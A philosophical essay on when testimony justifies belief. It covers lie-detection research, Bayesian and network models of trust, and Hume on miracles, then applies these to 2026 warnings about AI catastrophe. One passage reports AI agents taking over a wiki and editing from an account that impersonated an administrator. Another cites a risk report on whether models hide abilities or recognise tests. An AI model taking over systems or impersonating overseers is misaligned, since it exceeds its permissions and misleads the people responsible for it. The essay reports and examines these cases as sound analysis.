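Michaelian concludes that monitoring is about as reliable as blind trust no matter how honest speakers are, and that blind trust may be the better policy because it produces more true beliefs. In the last row, the monitoring hearer rejects 31 sincere statements for every lie she avoids believing.

In *Against Credibility* (2012), Joseph Shieber similarly argued that, given the evidence, we can't reasonably require hearers to monitor speakers' credibility. If reductionism requires hearers to be good at spotting false testimony, and they aren't, then it implies that people have far fewer justified beliefs than we normally suppose.

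Michaelian's figures probably exaggerate how much harm monitoring does in ordinary life. The judges in these experiments knew that some of the speakers were lying and had to give a verdict on every statement. Fricker's hearer rejects a statement only when something seems wrong, and otherwise believes it. If she reacted only to the few people who blush and stammer, she would catch a small number of lies and reject hardly any truths. That would be slightly better than blind trust, but a much smaller benefit than Fricker claims for monitoring.

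Michaelian also assumes that both hearers take a speaker to be *competent* unless they already know otherwise. Fricker allows this only on everyday subjects. So the two policies are roughly equal for directions to a hotel, but the lie-detection studies don't show that they are equal for a stranger's opinion about drinking water or AI.

Michaelian is more pessimistic about *knowledge*. He assumes that a person knows something only if her belief is sensitive, meaning she would not have held it if it were false. If the man in the street had been lying about the hotel, the traveller would probably have believed him anyway. So her belief is justified if most people are honest, but at first it isn't knowledge.

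Michaelian thinks the hearer's belief can become knowledge later, and bases this on a study of how people discover lies. Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students about a lie someone had told them. Of the students who remembered one, 32 per cent had found out from another person, 18 per cent from physical evidence and 2 per cent from the liar's behaviour alone. Most discovered the lie well after hearing it. Michaelian says the hearer's belief becomes sensitive once enough time has passed that a lie would have come to light. This is more likely for important statements by people she will deal with again than for trivial remarks by strangers.

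If knowledge requires sensitivity, the traveller knows where her hotel is only if she would have discovered a lie about it, which is odd. Many philosophers reject sensitivity as too strict a condition for knowledge, and this example is a good reason to agree with them. Without that condition, Michaelian's comparison of the two policies still holds, but most of his pessimism about knowledge is unsupported.

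### Plausibility, motive and competence

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have evolved abilities for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them from misinformation. If hearers believed everything, speakers could exploit them freely, and listening would eventually stop being worthwhile. Since people still listen, the argument goes, they must have some protection. It includes checking whether a statement fits what they already believe, which they can do without considering the speaker, and judging whether the speaker is well informed and means well.

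Michaelian accused them of relying on people's ability to read a liar's manner. Graham replies that they never did, and that in his own account hearers filter testimony by checking past accuracy and whether the message is coherent. People who are bad at judging faces may still be good at these other checks.

Fricker answers Shieber in a similar way. She says the experiments remove most of the evidence a hearer normally has. Outside the laboratory, a hearer may know what sort of person is speaking, whether he has lied before and whether he has anything to gain. Few people, for example, would lie about having taken an umbrella to work on a wet day. Shieber also cites experiments in which people were more willing to believe someone dressed as a doctor, or to obey someone in a guard's uniform. He takes these to show that hearers respond to appearances instead of competence. Fricker thinks it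 is reasonable to rely on such signs in a society where most people dressed as doctors *are* doctors.

This is a much better defence than her complaint about artificial lies. Graham accepts that these other kinds of evidence can support trust, but doubts that they give Fricker everything she wanted. The ability to detect sincerity was supposed to give hearers a reason to trust on every occasion, without relying on other people's testimony. Hearers often learn about a speaker's role or motives from testimony, which Fricker's coherentism allows, but sometimes they lack this knowledge.

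Park's study gives the vigilance theory only mixed support. It suggests that people discover lies by comparing statements with other evidence, but usually only after they have believed the lies. But a study that asks people about lies they remember will probably miss many that they immediately dismissed as absurd.

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian argues that speakers' honesty does more than hearers' vigilance to keep communication reliable. The two explanations may be connected, because vigilance can help to make speakers honest. If a few well-informed hearers catch liars and damage their reputations, speakers have a reason to be truthful to everyone. A traveller who never checks what she is told would then benefit from other people's vigilance, though much less on subjects that nobody can check.

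Checking plausibility also helps little on unfamiliar subjects. Someone who has never thought about AI might accept the claim that it may cause human extinction because nothing she believes contradicts it, or dismiss the claim because it is unlike anything she has heard. Either reaction would be weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

### From findings to justification

Experiments can refute some of the factual premises in these arguments, such as Fricker's claim that insincere speakers very often betray themselves in their manner. Graham is right that philosophers should stop relying on that claim. Reductionists can also point to the work with children when critics claim that a four-year-old has no evidence about whom to trust.

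It is harder to conclude from such findings what justifies a belief. Suppose 98 per cent of what people in a town say is true, but a new arrival has no evidence of this. Graham could say that she is entitled to believe the next person she meets, and a reductionist could deny it. They would agree on the 98 per cent figure, and surveying the town further would not settle their dispute.

The argument that reductionism makes justification scarce also needs a premise about how much justification there is. Fricker distinguishes two versions of this premise. On the strong version, most beliefs that people ordinarily form by accepting knowledgeable testimony are knowledge. If that is true and hearers cannot filter out false reports, a theory that requires them to do so must be wrong. On the weak version, testimony can give us knowledge and sometimes does. Fricker accepts only the weak version as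 a constraint, so she can respond to discouraging results by saying that people are too credulous and should do better.

She says her view would be in trouble only if false testimony were common in nearly every society and people could not learn to respond to it more carefully. People can probably learn to do this. Training has made them only slightly better, at best, at recognising liars, but they can learn how poor they are at it and suspend judgment when a lie is a real possibility. They can also stop treating a confident manner as evidence of honesty, and neither theory of justification supports treating it that way.

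## Mathematical models of trust

Even a hearer who knows how often people tell the truth must combine that figure with what she already thinks about the particular claim. Probability theory has a rule for this, and philosophers have used it to study reports of strange events, speakers of unknown reliability, and communities whose members learn from each other.

### Bayes' rule

The rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 90 per cent is odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99.

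odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make this statement if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow explain it in *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) with a pregnancy test. The makers try the test on many women and divide the share of pregnant women who test positive by the share of other women who do. Only the ratio matters, not how often the speaker makes statements. A talkative man who would assert a claim with a probability of 90 per cent if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false has a ratio of nine, as does a quiet man whose figures are 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

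The table shows what a hearer should think after listening to speakers with a ratio of nine.

| Probability before | After one speaker | After two independent speakers | After three independent speakers | After three who repeat one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% | 8% |

In the second row the odds start at 1 to 99. One speaker raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent, and each further speaker multiplies them by nine again. The hearer trusts the speaker equally in both rows, but one speaker's word makes the first claim very probable and leaves the second improbable.

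The last column differs because the speakers are not independent. If all three read the same article, the second and third would repeat its claim whether or not the claim was true. Once the first has spoken, the others' likelihood ratio is one, so their testimony leaves the odds unchanged. Most real groups of speakers fall somewhere between the last two columns.

### Hume on extraordinary events

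The second row supports a point Hume makes in *Of Miracles*. He bases our trust in witnesses on past experience, which also leads us to expect some events and not others. When a witness reports something we have seldom or never seen, the two kinds of experience conflict, and Hume says the hearer should follow the stronger with only as much confidence as remains after subtracting the weaker. He cites a Roman proverb about a story that one would not believe even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty. Bayes' rule multiplies where Hume subtracts, but it also implies that a reliable witness's report may not be enough to justify believing in an improbable event.

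Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard about frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. If the prince gave frost a probability of 1 per cent and each independent report had a likelihood ratio of nine, he was right to doubt the first traveller, but he should have believed in frost once three or four had told him about it.

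It is less clear that he should have started as low as 1 per cent. In a note, Hume concedes that frost was not contrary to the prince's experience, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. Hume still thinks the prince needed strong testimony, because water freezes all at once and nothing in a hot country would lead anyone to expect that. But he says that the people of Sumatra, who have only seen liquid water, can't reasonably be sure what happens to it in a Russian winter. That seems to be a reason for them to be unsure about frost, not to think it very unlikely.

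Hume thinks miracles are different because they violate laws of nature that all our experience supports. His maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless the testimony's falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event. In terms of odds, a hearer should think the event more likely than not only if the combined likelihood ratio of all the testimony exceeds the odds against the event. If those odds are 99 to 1 and each independent speaker has a likelihood ratio of 9, two speakers are too few, since their combined ratio is 81, but three are enough, with 729. At a million to one, the hearer would need seven.

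Hume also gives reasons to think that the likelihood ratio is low for marvellous stories. People enjoy being astonished and astonishing others, so such stories spread whether or not they are true. He compares them to village gossip, in which neighbours say that any two young people of equal rank will marry once they have met twice.

Hume accepts that testimony could establish some extraordinary events. If all authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers found the same tradition everywhere, he thinks philosophers should accept that it happened and look for the cause. But if every historian of England reported that Queen Elizabeth died, was buried for a month and then ruled for three more years, he would conclude that somebody had faked her death. He treats the cases differently because he thinks many analogies make the decay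 of nature somewhat probable, while nothing makes a resurrection probable and human trickery is common.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who arranged the publication of his friend Bayes's work on probability, answered Hume in 1767 by pointing out that we constantly believe reports of very improbable events. The odds against any particular number winning a lottery are enormous, yet when a newspaper prints the winning number, nobody thinks the report is probably mistaken.

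Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a witness reports the winning number correctly 99 per cent of the time. He says that ticket 437 has won.

1. Before he speaks, the odds that 437 has won are 1 to 999.
2. If 437 has won, the probability that he says "437" is 0.99.
3. If another ticket has won, he makes a mistake with probability 0.01, and there are 999 wrong numbers he could give. If his errors are spread evenly, the probability that he says "437" is 0.01 / 999.
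4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 / (0.01 / 999), or 98,901.
5. The odds after he speaks are 98,901 to 999, or 99 to 1. He is still 99 per cent credible.

Now suppose that the witness is equally accurate about whether an event happened, and he says that it did. The event also had a probability of one in 1,000. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the probability that he says "yes" when the truth is "no" is the full 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 99, and the probability that the event happened is only about 9 per cent.

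So Price is right that an improbable event doesn't always need extraordinary testimony, but his example doesn't refute Hume. The strength of testimony depends on how likely the witness was to report *this* event if it had not happened. Some ticket had to win, and a careless witness had no particular reason to say "437". If the witness owns ticket 437 and claims it has won whenever he doesn't read out the true number, the probability that it won falls to 9 per cent again. A false report of a miracle resembles this case, since people who invent stories tend to choose marvels.

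Everyday testimony is often more like the lottery. Before the stranger in Graham's example said she grew up in Spokane, it was very unlikely that she had, but it was just as unlikely that she would name Spokane if she hadn't. Detailed agreement is such good evidence for the same reason. If two witnesses who are each right only half the time independently say that ticket 437 won, the probability that it did is 99.9 per cent, because they would hardly ever make the same mistake.

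### Estimating reliability along with the claim

In these examples the hearer knows the likelihood ratio, but she rarely knows it when the speaker is a stranger. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model in 2003 that lets her judge the claim and the speaker's reliability together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with a later model by Erik Olsson.

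Bovens and Hartmann assume that a speaker is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device. Let *h* be the hearer's initial probability for the claim and *r* her initial probability that the speaker is reliable. An unreliable speaker asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. So if the claim is true, the probability that she hears it is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*, and if it is false, the probability is (1 − *r*)*a*. After the speaker asserts the claim, it follows from Bayes' rule that

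- the probability of the claim is *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*), and
- the probability that the speaker is reliable is *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*).

If *r* is 80 per cent and *a* is a half, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or nine, as before.

| Probability of the claim before | Probability of the claim after | Probability that the speaker is reliable (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
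| 1% | 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 88% |

If the hearer first thought the claim very unlikely, hearing it makes her slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the speaker. Most of us would react this way to someone who told us that the earth is flat. Her trust can recover if other speakers independently make the same claim. For the claim that began at 1 per cent, a second speaker of the same kind raises the probability that the first is reliable from 7 to 40 per cent, and a third raises it to 78 per cent. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested people on independent speakers and on speakers who shared a background, and found that people revise their trust broadly as this model predicts.

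Fricker wanted hearers to assess a speaker before considering how implausible his statement is. In this model, that assessment can set the starting value of *r*, but once he has spoken, what he said is also evidence about him.

The hearer must not use this evidence twice. Suppose she hears the claim she thought 1 per cent likely and lowers her trust in the speaker to 7 per cent. If she then treats his testimony as weak evidence and recalculates using the lower figure, the claim's probability comes out at about 1 per cent, almost as if he had not spoken. She has counted the claim's implausibility once against the claim and again, through her lowered trust in the speaker, against the only evidence for it. This mistake is easy to make, and it would let a person dismiss every report she did not already believe.

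Both models also have limitations. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a speaker who contradicts himself once must be a random device, so the hearer should ignore everything he has said on the matter. Olsson's hearer instead considers every degree of reliability, from a speaker who is always right to one who is always wrong. If she comes to think someone is usually wrong, she counts his assertions as evidence *against* what he says.

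### Judging speakers by agreement with oneself

Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning how reliable a speaker is. The hearer can check the speaker's past statements against what happened, as the makers of the pregnancy test did, or compare what the speaker says with what the hearer already believes. Both models use the second method. It can be used on any subject, even one where nobody can check the outcome, but the hearer's own beliefs may be wrong.

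To test how well revising trust works, Merdes and colleagues simulated hearers who each received ten reports from one speaker about a single claim. Some hearers revised their trust after every report, using either Bovens and Hartmann's method or Olsson's. Others assumed throughout that the speaker was right about two-thirds of the time. Merdes and colleagues varied the speaker's true reliability from always wrong to always right, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

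When the hearers began undecided about the claim, those who revised their trust ended up with hardly more accurate beliefs than those who did not. None of them could recognise a consistent liar. A liar's reports agree with one another, so a hearer who starts out mildly trusting soon believes him, and each new lie then seems to confirm his honesty. Hearers did better with liars if they knew beforehand how often claims of that kind were true. But when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the hearers who revised their trust relied so heavily on this knowledge that they almost ignored the speaker.

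In their later study, Hahn and colleagues connected 30, 60 or 90 simulated people in a network, where they received evidence from the world and could tell their neighbours whether they thought a claim was true. When people judged others' reliability by whether they agreed with them, this again made little difference to accuracy, but it made the community more likely to contain both people almost certain that the claim was true and people almost certain that it was false. Talking to neighbours also made this division more likely, even when people's trust in each other was fixed. Together, the two could increase division by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined effect was larger in larger networks.

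The simulated people had no political loyalties and wanted only to believe the truth. So when two sides of a dispute each regard the other's experts as unreliable, that doesn't show that either side is biased. But an expert's agreement with us on the disputed question is poor evidence that the expert is reliable, unless we have an independent reason to think we are right.

### Communities with different rules of trust

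Other simulations compare rules that resemble the philosophical positions. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, compares six rules for deciding whom to believe, using a model in which medical researchers each study one pill. Researchers who study the same pill share their data. A researcher can learn about any other pill only by asking her neighbours in the network whether they think it works.

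| Rule | Whom a researcher believes about a pill she does not study | Does everyone end up right, if nobody mishears? |
|---|---|---|
| Reidian | A neighbour chosen at random | Yes |
| Reidian, by majority | Most of her neighbours | No |
| Expert-trusting | A neighbour who studies the pill, or a random one if none does | Yes |
| Expert-trusting, by majority | Most of the neighbours who study it, or most of all her neighbours if none does | No |
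| Proximity | The neighbour with the shortest chain of contacts to someone who studies it | Yes |
| Proximity, by majority | Most of the neighbours with the shortest chains | Yes |

Two of the majority rules fail because a close-knit group can become an echo chamber. If everyone in the group holds the same false belief, most of each member's neighbours agree with her, and an outside expert cannot change that majority.

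Mayo-Wilson then simulated the four successful rules on about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 researchers. The rules took about equally long to bring everyone to the truth, except on the easiest problems, where Reidians were slower. He explains that discovering something difficult usually takes far longer than spreading the news. People tried to fly for millennia, but once the first aeroplanes worked, the knowledge spread around the world within a few years.

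When researchers sometimes mishear one another, no rule that relies on a limited memory brings everyone permanently to the truth, but the rules differ in how many false beliefs remain. Reidians had the most, followed by expert-trusters, those who used proximity, and those who used proximity by majority. Communities in which researchers mostly talked to others in their own field made discoveries faster but passed them on less accurately, because the news travelled through more people before reaching other fields. This loss of accuracy was greatest for Reidians and expert-trusters.

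Blind trust does well here partly because the model assumes that every researcher eventually finds the truth about her own pill and that nobody lies, so any chain of trust leads back to someone who will be right. Reidians would probably do much worse if some fields never received good evidence. But Merdes and colleagues mention a simulation that Kevin Zollman published in 2015, in which people who trusted without trying to judge reliability also often did better than those who looked for the most reliable speakers.

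Public track records can fail to solve the problem. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin herself, sees every colleague's full record, and listens to those whose predictions have been best so far. These scientists ended up less accurate on average than scientists who ignored each other. In the early rounds some had good records by luck, the others adopted their opinions, and soon everyone's predictions were so similar that nobody could tell from the records who was best.

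Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and a little when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang doubts that either remedy is practical, because evidence is often expensive and each scientist has good reason to prefer colleagues who have done well.

Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, reached a more hopeful result using answers from real people. They took the judgments of 376 Americans on 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them false, and made each person into a simulated agent. In every round, each agent considered a random claim, consulted another agent, and learned the truth. If the other agent's answer was better than her own, she became more likely to consult that agent again. Over 1,000 rounds, the agents came to consult the most accurate among them most often. In a typical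 run, the correlation between agents' accuracy and how often they were consulted reached about 0.81. When the agents pooled their experiences into a shared reputation, they identified the accurate agents faster.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from whether their agents can change their answers. Douven and Kriegeskorte's agents never do, so one agent's popularity can't make other agents' answers more like its own. Huang's scientists adopt the opinions of those they admire, which destroys the variety that made the records informative. Real experts are likely to be somewhere in between.

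In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad shows how much depends on such choices. He gave groups of ten simulated scientists the same evidence and varied how they communicated. Groups that shared their raw evidence or averaged their opinions generally did better than groups that did not communicate. Groups that exchanged bare statements about whether a hypothesis was true generally did worse. Scientists in these groups stated their opinion every round, and their neighbours counted each statement as new evidence even if the speaker had learned nothing new. This is the mistake of treating three people who repeat one source as three independent speakers, and it probably explains much of why these groups did worse.

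### Where the two sides disagree

Reductionists and anti-reductionists can both accept Bayes' rule, because it does not determine the likelihood ratio. A reductionist says the hearer may use a ratio of nine only if she has evidence that the speaker deserves it. An anti-reductionist says she may start with a fairly high ratio and lower it if she finds a defeater. Lackey holds that the speaker's true ratio matters as well as the hearer's estimate of it.

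In Olsson's model, a hearer who begins undecided about a claim, and thinks the speaker as likely to be wrong as right, can never learn anything from him. She needs some initial trust, which seems to favour anti-reductionism. But a reductionist can agree, and add that she should get this trust by checking what other speakers have told her, or in the indirect way that Shogenji describes. Merdes and colleagues justify an initial leaning towards trust by observing that people would not bother to communicate unless others were right more often than wrong. A reductionist could count this as part of the hearer's evidence, and Graham could count it as part of what entitles her to trust.

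The simulations show only how accurate people become if they follow a rule. Like a survey of an honest town, they don't settle where the starting trust should come from.

The claim's starting probability is separate from trust in the speaker and can matter more. If the hearer cuts the speaker's likelihood ratio from nine to three, a claim that began at 50 per cent reaches 75 per cent instead of 90, and one that began at 1 per cent reaches 3 per cent instead of 8. At either ratio, moving the starting point from 1 to 50 per cent changes the result far more than the cut in trust does. If good evidence makes the claim improbable, she has a rebutting defeater, and both sides would say she should not believe it on a single speaker's word. But if she is in the prince's position, and has never observed anything like the conditions the speaker describes, neither theory of testimony gives her a starting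 probability.

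## What each view permits on hearing that AI may cause a catastrophe

In September 2026 many people were in something like the prince's position. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly and wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen recounts these warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) but is not persuaded by them. But by 16 September polling had found that a majority of Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Few of them can have examined the evidence themselves.

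### What people have been told

Some of what people hear about AI is reports of what a system did. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They made some edits from an account whose name imitated an administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "e". Anyone with the wiki's records can check this, much as the traveller can check directions. Moody objects to the word "rogue", which adds an interpretation to the report. A hearer can be justified in believing that agents made the account without being justified in believing that they rebelled.

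Other statements are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one from May 2026 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. Someone could accept this forecast and still expect the successor to be safe.

Claims about danger are often conditional. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that we should expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. Experts' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* implied that a deadly global catastrophe is about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. A hearer who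 accepts either claim still has to find out whether its condition will be met.

Several sources report probabilities of catastrophe itself. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several from researchers, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds one from Neel Nanda. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the estimates of 272 experts.

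| Who gave the estimate | Probability | Of what, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction; no date reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction; no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
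| AI researchers in 2023 (median of 1,321) | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no date given |
| Panel of 272 experts | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | A catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 |

These estimates concern different events, so they disagree less than they appear to. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the panel's answers are very weak evidence about extinction. Williams's overall estimate could also be much lower than 70 per cent if he thought regulation likely.

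It is also unclear what would make such a speaker competent. Fricker's test is whether the statement would be true if he made it sincerely. If Hubinger means only that he is more than 10 per cent confident of extinction, he passes easily, since people usually know their own opinions, but his hearers learn only what he thinks. His claim is much more useful if he means that the evidence supports that figure, but then his hearers need a reason to think he has judged the evidence well.

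Finally, some statements are calls for action. In 2023 the signatories of a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field according to Bensinger and colleagues. In October 2025 the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support for it. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced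 systems.

Neither statement includes a probability. A scientist who put the risk at 1 per cent could have signed both, and so could one who put it at 50 per cent. A signature therefore shows that a scientist takes the risk seriously, but not how large he thinks it is. Whether to give up the benefits of a technology to avoid a small risk is also partly a question of values, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

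### Reassurance is testimony too

Someone who says AI will *not* cause a catastrophe is also making a prediction, and a hearer needs as much reason to believe them as to believe someone who says it will.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims nobody intended, was low. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that experience with earlier models made severe undetected misalignment unlikely. It also listed ways this assessment could be wrong. One was that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

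METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, though it cut nothing.

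A hearer who accepted the reassurance because Anthropic's argument convinced her should therefore be less confident in that argument. She may still have a reason to accept the conclusion, since reviewers who criticised the argument reached the same conclusion on other grounds. METR has not always endorsed Anthropic's claims. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim that another risk was very low.

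This reassurance from Anthropic's report also covers only the models the company had in July 2026, while Hubinger, who works there, was estimating what AI might do in the next ten years. The two statements could both be true, so a reader who doubts both because they seem to contradict each other has made a mistake.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer another kind of reassurance. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations change too slowly for the transformation to happen all at once. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. If they are right, there is reason to doubt forecasts of a sudden takeover. But they also want society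 to prepare a broad range of defences against AI risks, so a hearer who cited them as proof that there is no danger would misreport them.

### Three beliefs a hearer might form

A person who hears these warnings might come to believe that AI *will* cause a catastrophe, that there is a *serious chance* it will, or that *qualified people think* there is a serious chance. In the arguments below, a serious chance means at least 1 per cent, which seems reasonable when the harm is human extinction.

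Very little of this testimony supports the belief that a catastrophe will happen. Most of the speakers give probabilities of 50 per cent or less, and the more confident ones attach conditions. A newspaper reader who becomes certain that AI will kill her believes something that almost none of them told her.

It is much easier to establish that qualified people think there is a serious chance of catastrophe, because this is a claim about what people say now. Of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey, 1,321 answered the question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half gave that figure or higher, and some much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the concern that the survey leaned towards alarmism. If it did, the median for all researchers may be lower, but many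 qualified people would still have given answers above 1 per cent.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and that their answers differed greatly from the familiar story about existential threats. This conflicts with concern about extinction less than it may seem to, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about false information, which she sees every day. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views among researchers. That is a fair complaint, and a survey is less vulnerable to this problem than a list of signatories.

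Agreement among many people is poor evidence if the way they came together favours one opinion. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate beforehand was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' average. People who fear AI are presumably more likely to attend such an event. Asking a chatbot doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers, but the models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions.

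The theories of testimony differ mainly over the step from believing that "qualified people think there is a serious chance" to believing that "there is a serious chance", and over hearers who have not reached the first belief. Their defenders developed them for other cases, so the verdicts below extend the theories' principles to AI, and the defenders might apply them differently.

### A friend's word

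Suppose a gardener has never thought about AI, and a friend tells her there is a serious chance that it will wipe out humanity. He doesn't say how he knows. In her experience he is honest, and usually right about buses, plants and people they both know.

A follower of Hume would ask how often reports of this kind have proved true, and the gardener has no record of any. Her friend's accuracy about buses is some evidence of his character but very little evidence of his knowledge of AI. Fricker would separate his sincerity, which the gardener has good reason to assume, from his competence, which she has no good reason to assume. Both would tell her to suspend judgment about the risk. But if he had said that he read about the warnings in that morning's paper, Fricker would probably let her believe that he had read about them, since people are nearly always right about such recent events in their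 own lives.

Burge's principle entitles her to believe that the risk is serious, because she has no grounds for doubt. But it seems the principle would also have entitled her to believe her friend if he had said that AI *will* wipe out humanity. An anti-reductionist can answer that almost every adult has heard confident predictions of the end of the world that failed, and so has a defeater for that claim. That is a good answer, but the same experience also gives her some reason to doubt the more cautious claim. Reid would probably say only that she will be inclined to believe her friend, and Graham, in his earlier work, would probably say only that the friend's word gives her belief some support.

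What she may believe also depends on whom she happens to have lunch with. If another friend had told her that scientists had the problem under control, she would have been just as entitled to believe that. Once she has heard both, each statement counts against the other, and she should suspend judgment. Anti-reductionists could fairly reply that what anyone may believe depends on the evidence they happen to meet. But the gardener, unlike the traveller, could hold a mistaken belief for years.

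Lackey requires some positive reasons, and the gardener has plenty for thinking her friend honest. But he is the wrong kind of speaker for a report about AI catastrophe, so she probably doesn't have enough reason to believe him. She might if she knew that he worked in AI research, although Lackey would also require his statement to actually be reliable.

Philosophers who let the standard vary would disagree about her case. Nothing she does at lunch depends on whether he is right, so Bräuer's ordinary presumption seems to let her believe him. On Freedman's account she needs much more evidence, because her family's survival matters so much to her. But it matters just as much when someone tells her that AI is safe, and wrongly believing that could be worse than worrying needlessly, so Freedman should demand at least as much evidence for reassurance. Greco would probably treat his claim as new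 information for the gardener's community, since nobody in it has checked whether it is true.

### Disagreement and novelty

A newspaper reader knows Hubinger's estimate and that other experts disagree with him. She may have seen it in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), a headline that leaves out his ten-year limit. A journalist can confirm that Hubinger said this, but usually not that he is right. In Greco's terms, newspapers distribute checked information about what researchers have said, but the researchers' claims about the risk remain unchecked.

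She might take the experts' disagreement as a defeater for everything they say, and some of that disagreement is substantial. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But university researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies about scenarios in which AI progress becomes explosive.

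But disagreement affects her three possible beliefs differently. Suppose she trusts two groups of experts equally, and one puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. If she averages their estimates, which is crude but not unreasonable, she gets about 5 per cent. She should not believe that extinction will happen or that the chance is negligible, but she may still believe that the chance is serious. The average would fall below 1 per cent only if she gave the worried experts less than one eleventh of the weight.

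This makes it look too easy to establish a serious chance. She wouldn't average an astronomer's estimate with that of a small sect's leader who said there was a 10 per cent chance of the world ending this year. She gives the AI researchers more weight because they know how the systems work and have studied how they fail. Without these positive reasons, she could not say why Hubinger deserves a good deal of weight and the sect leader almost none. An anti-reductionist can say instead that she has strong grounds for doubting the sect leader. On either view, she will in practice need to compare the speakers.

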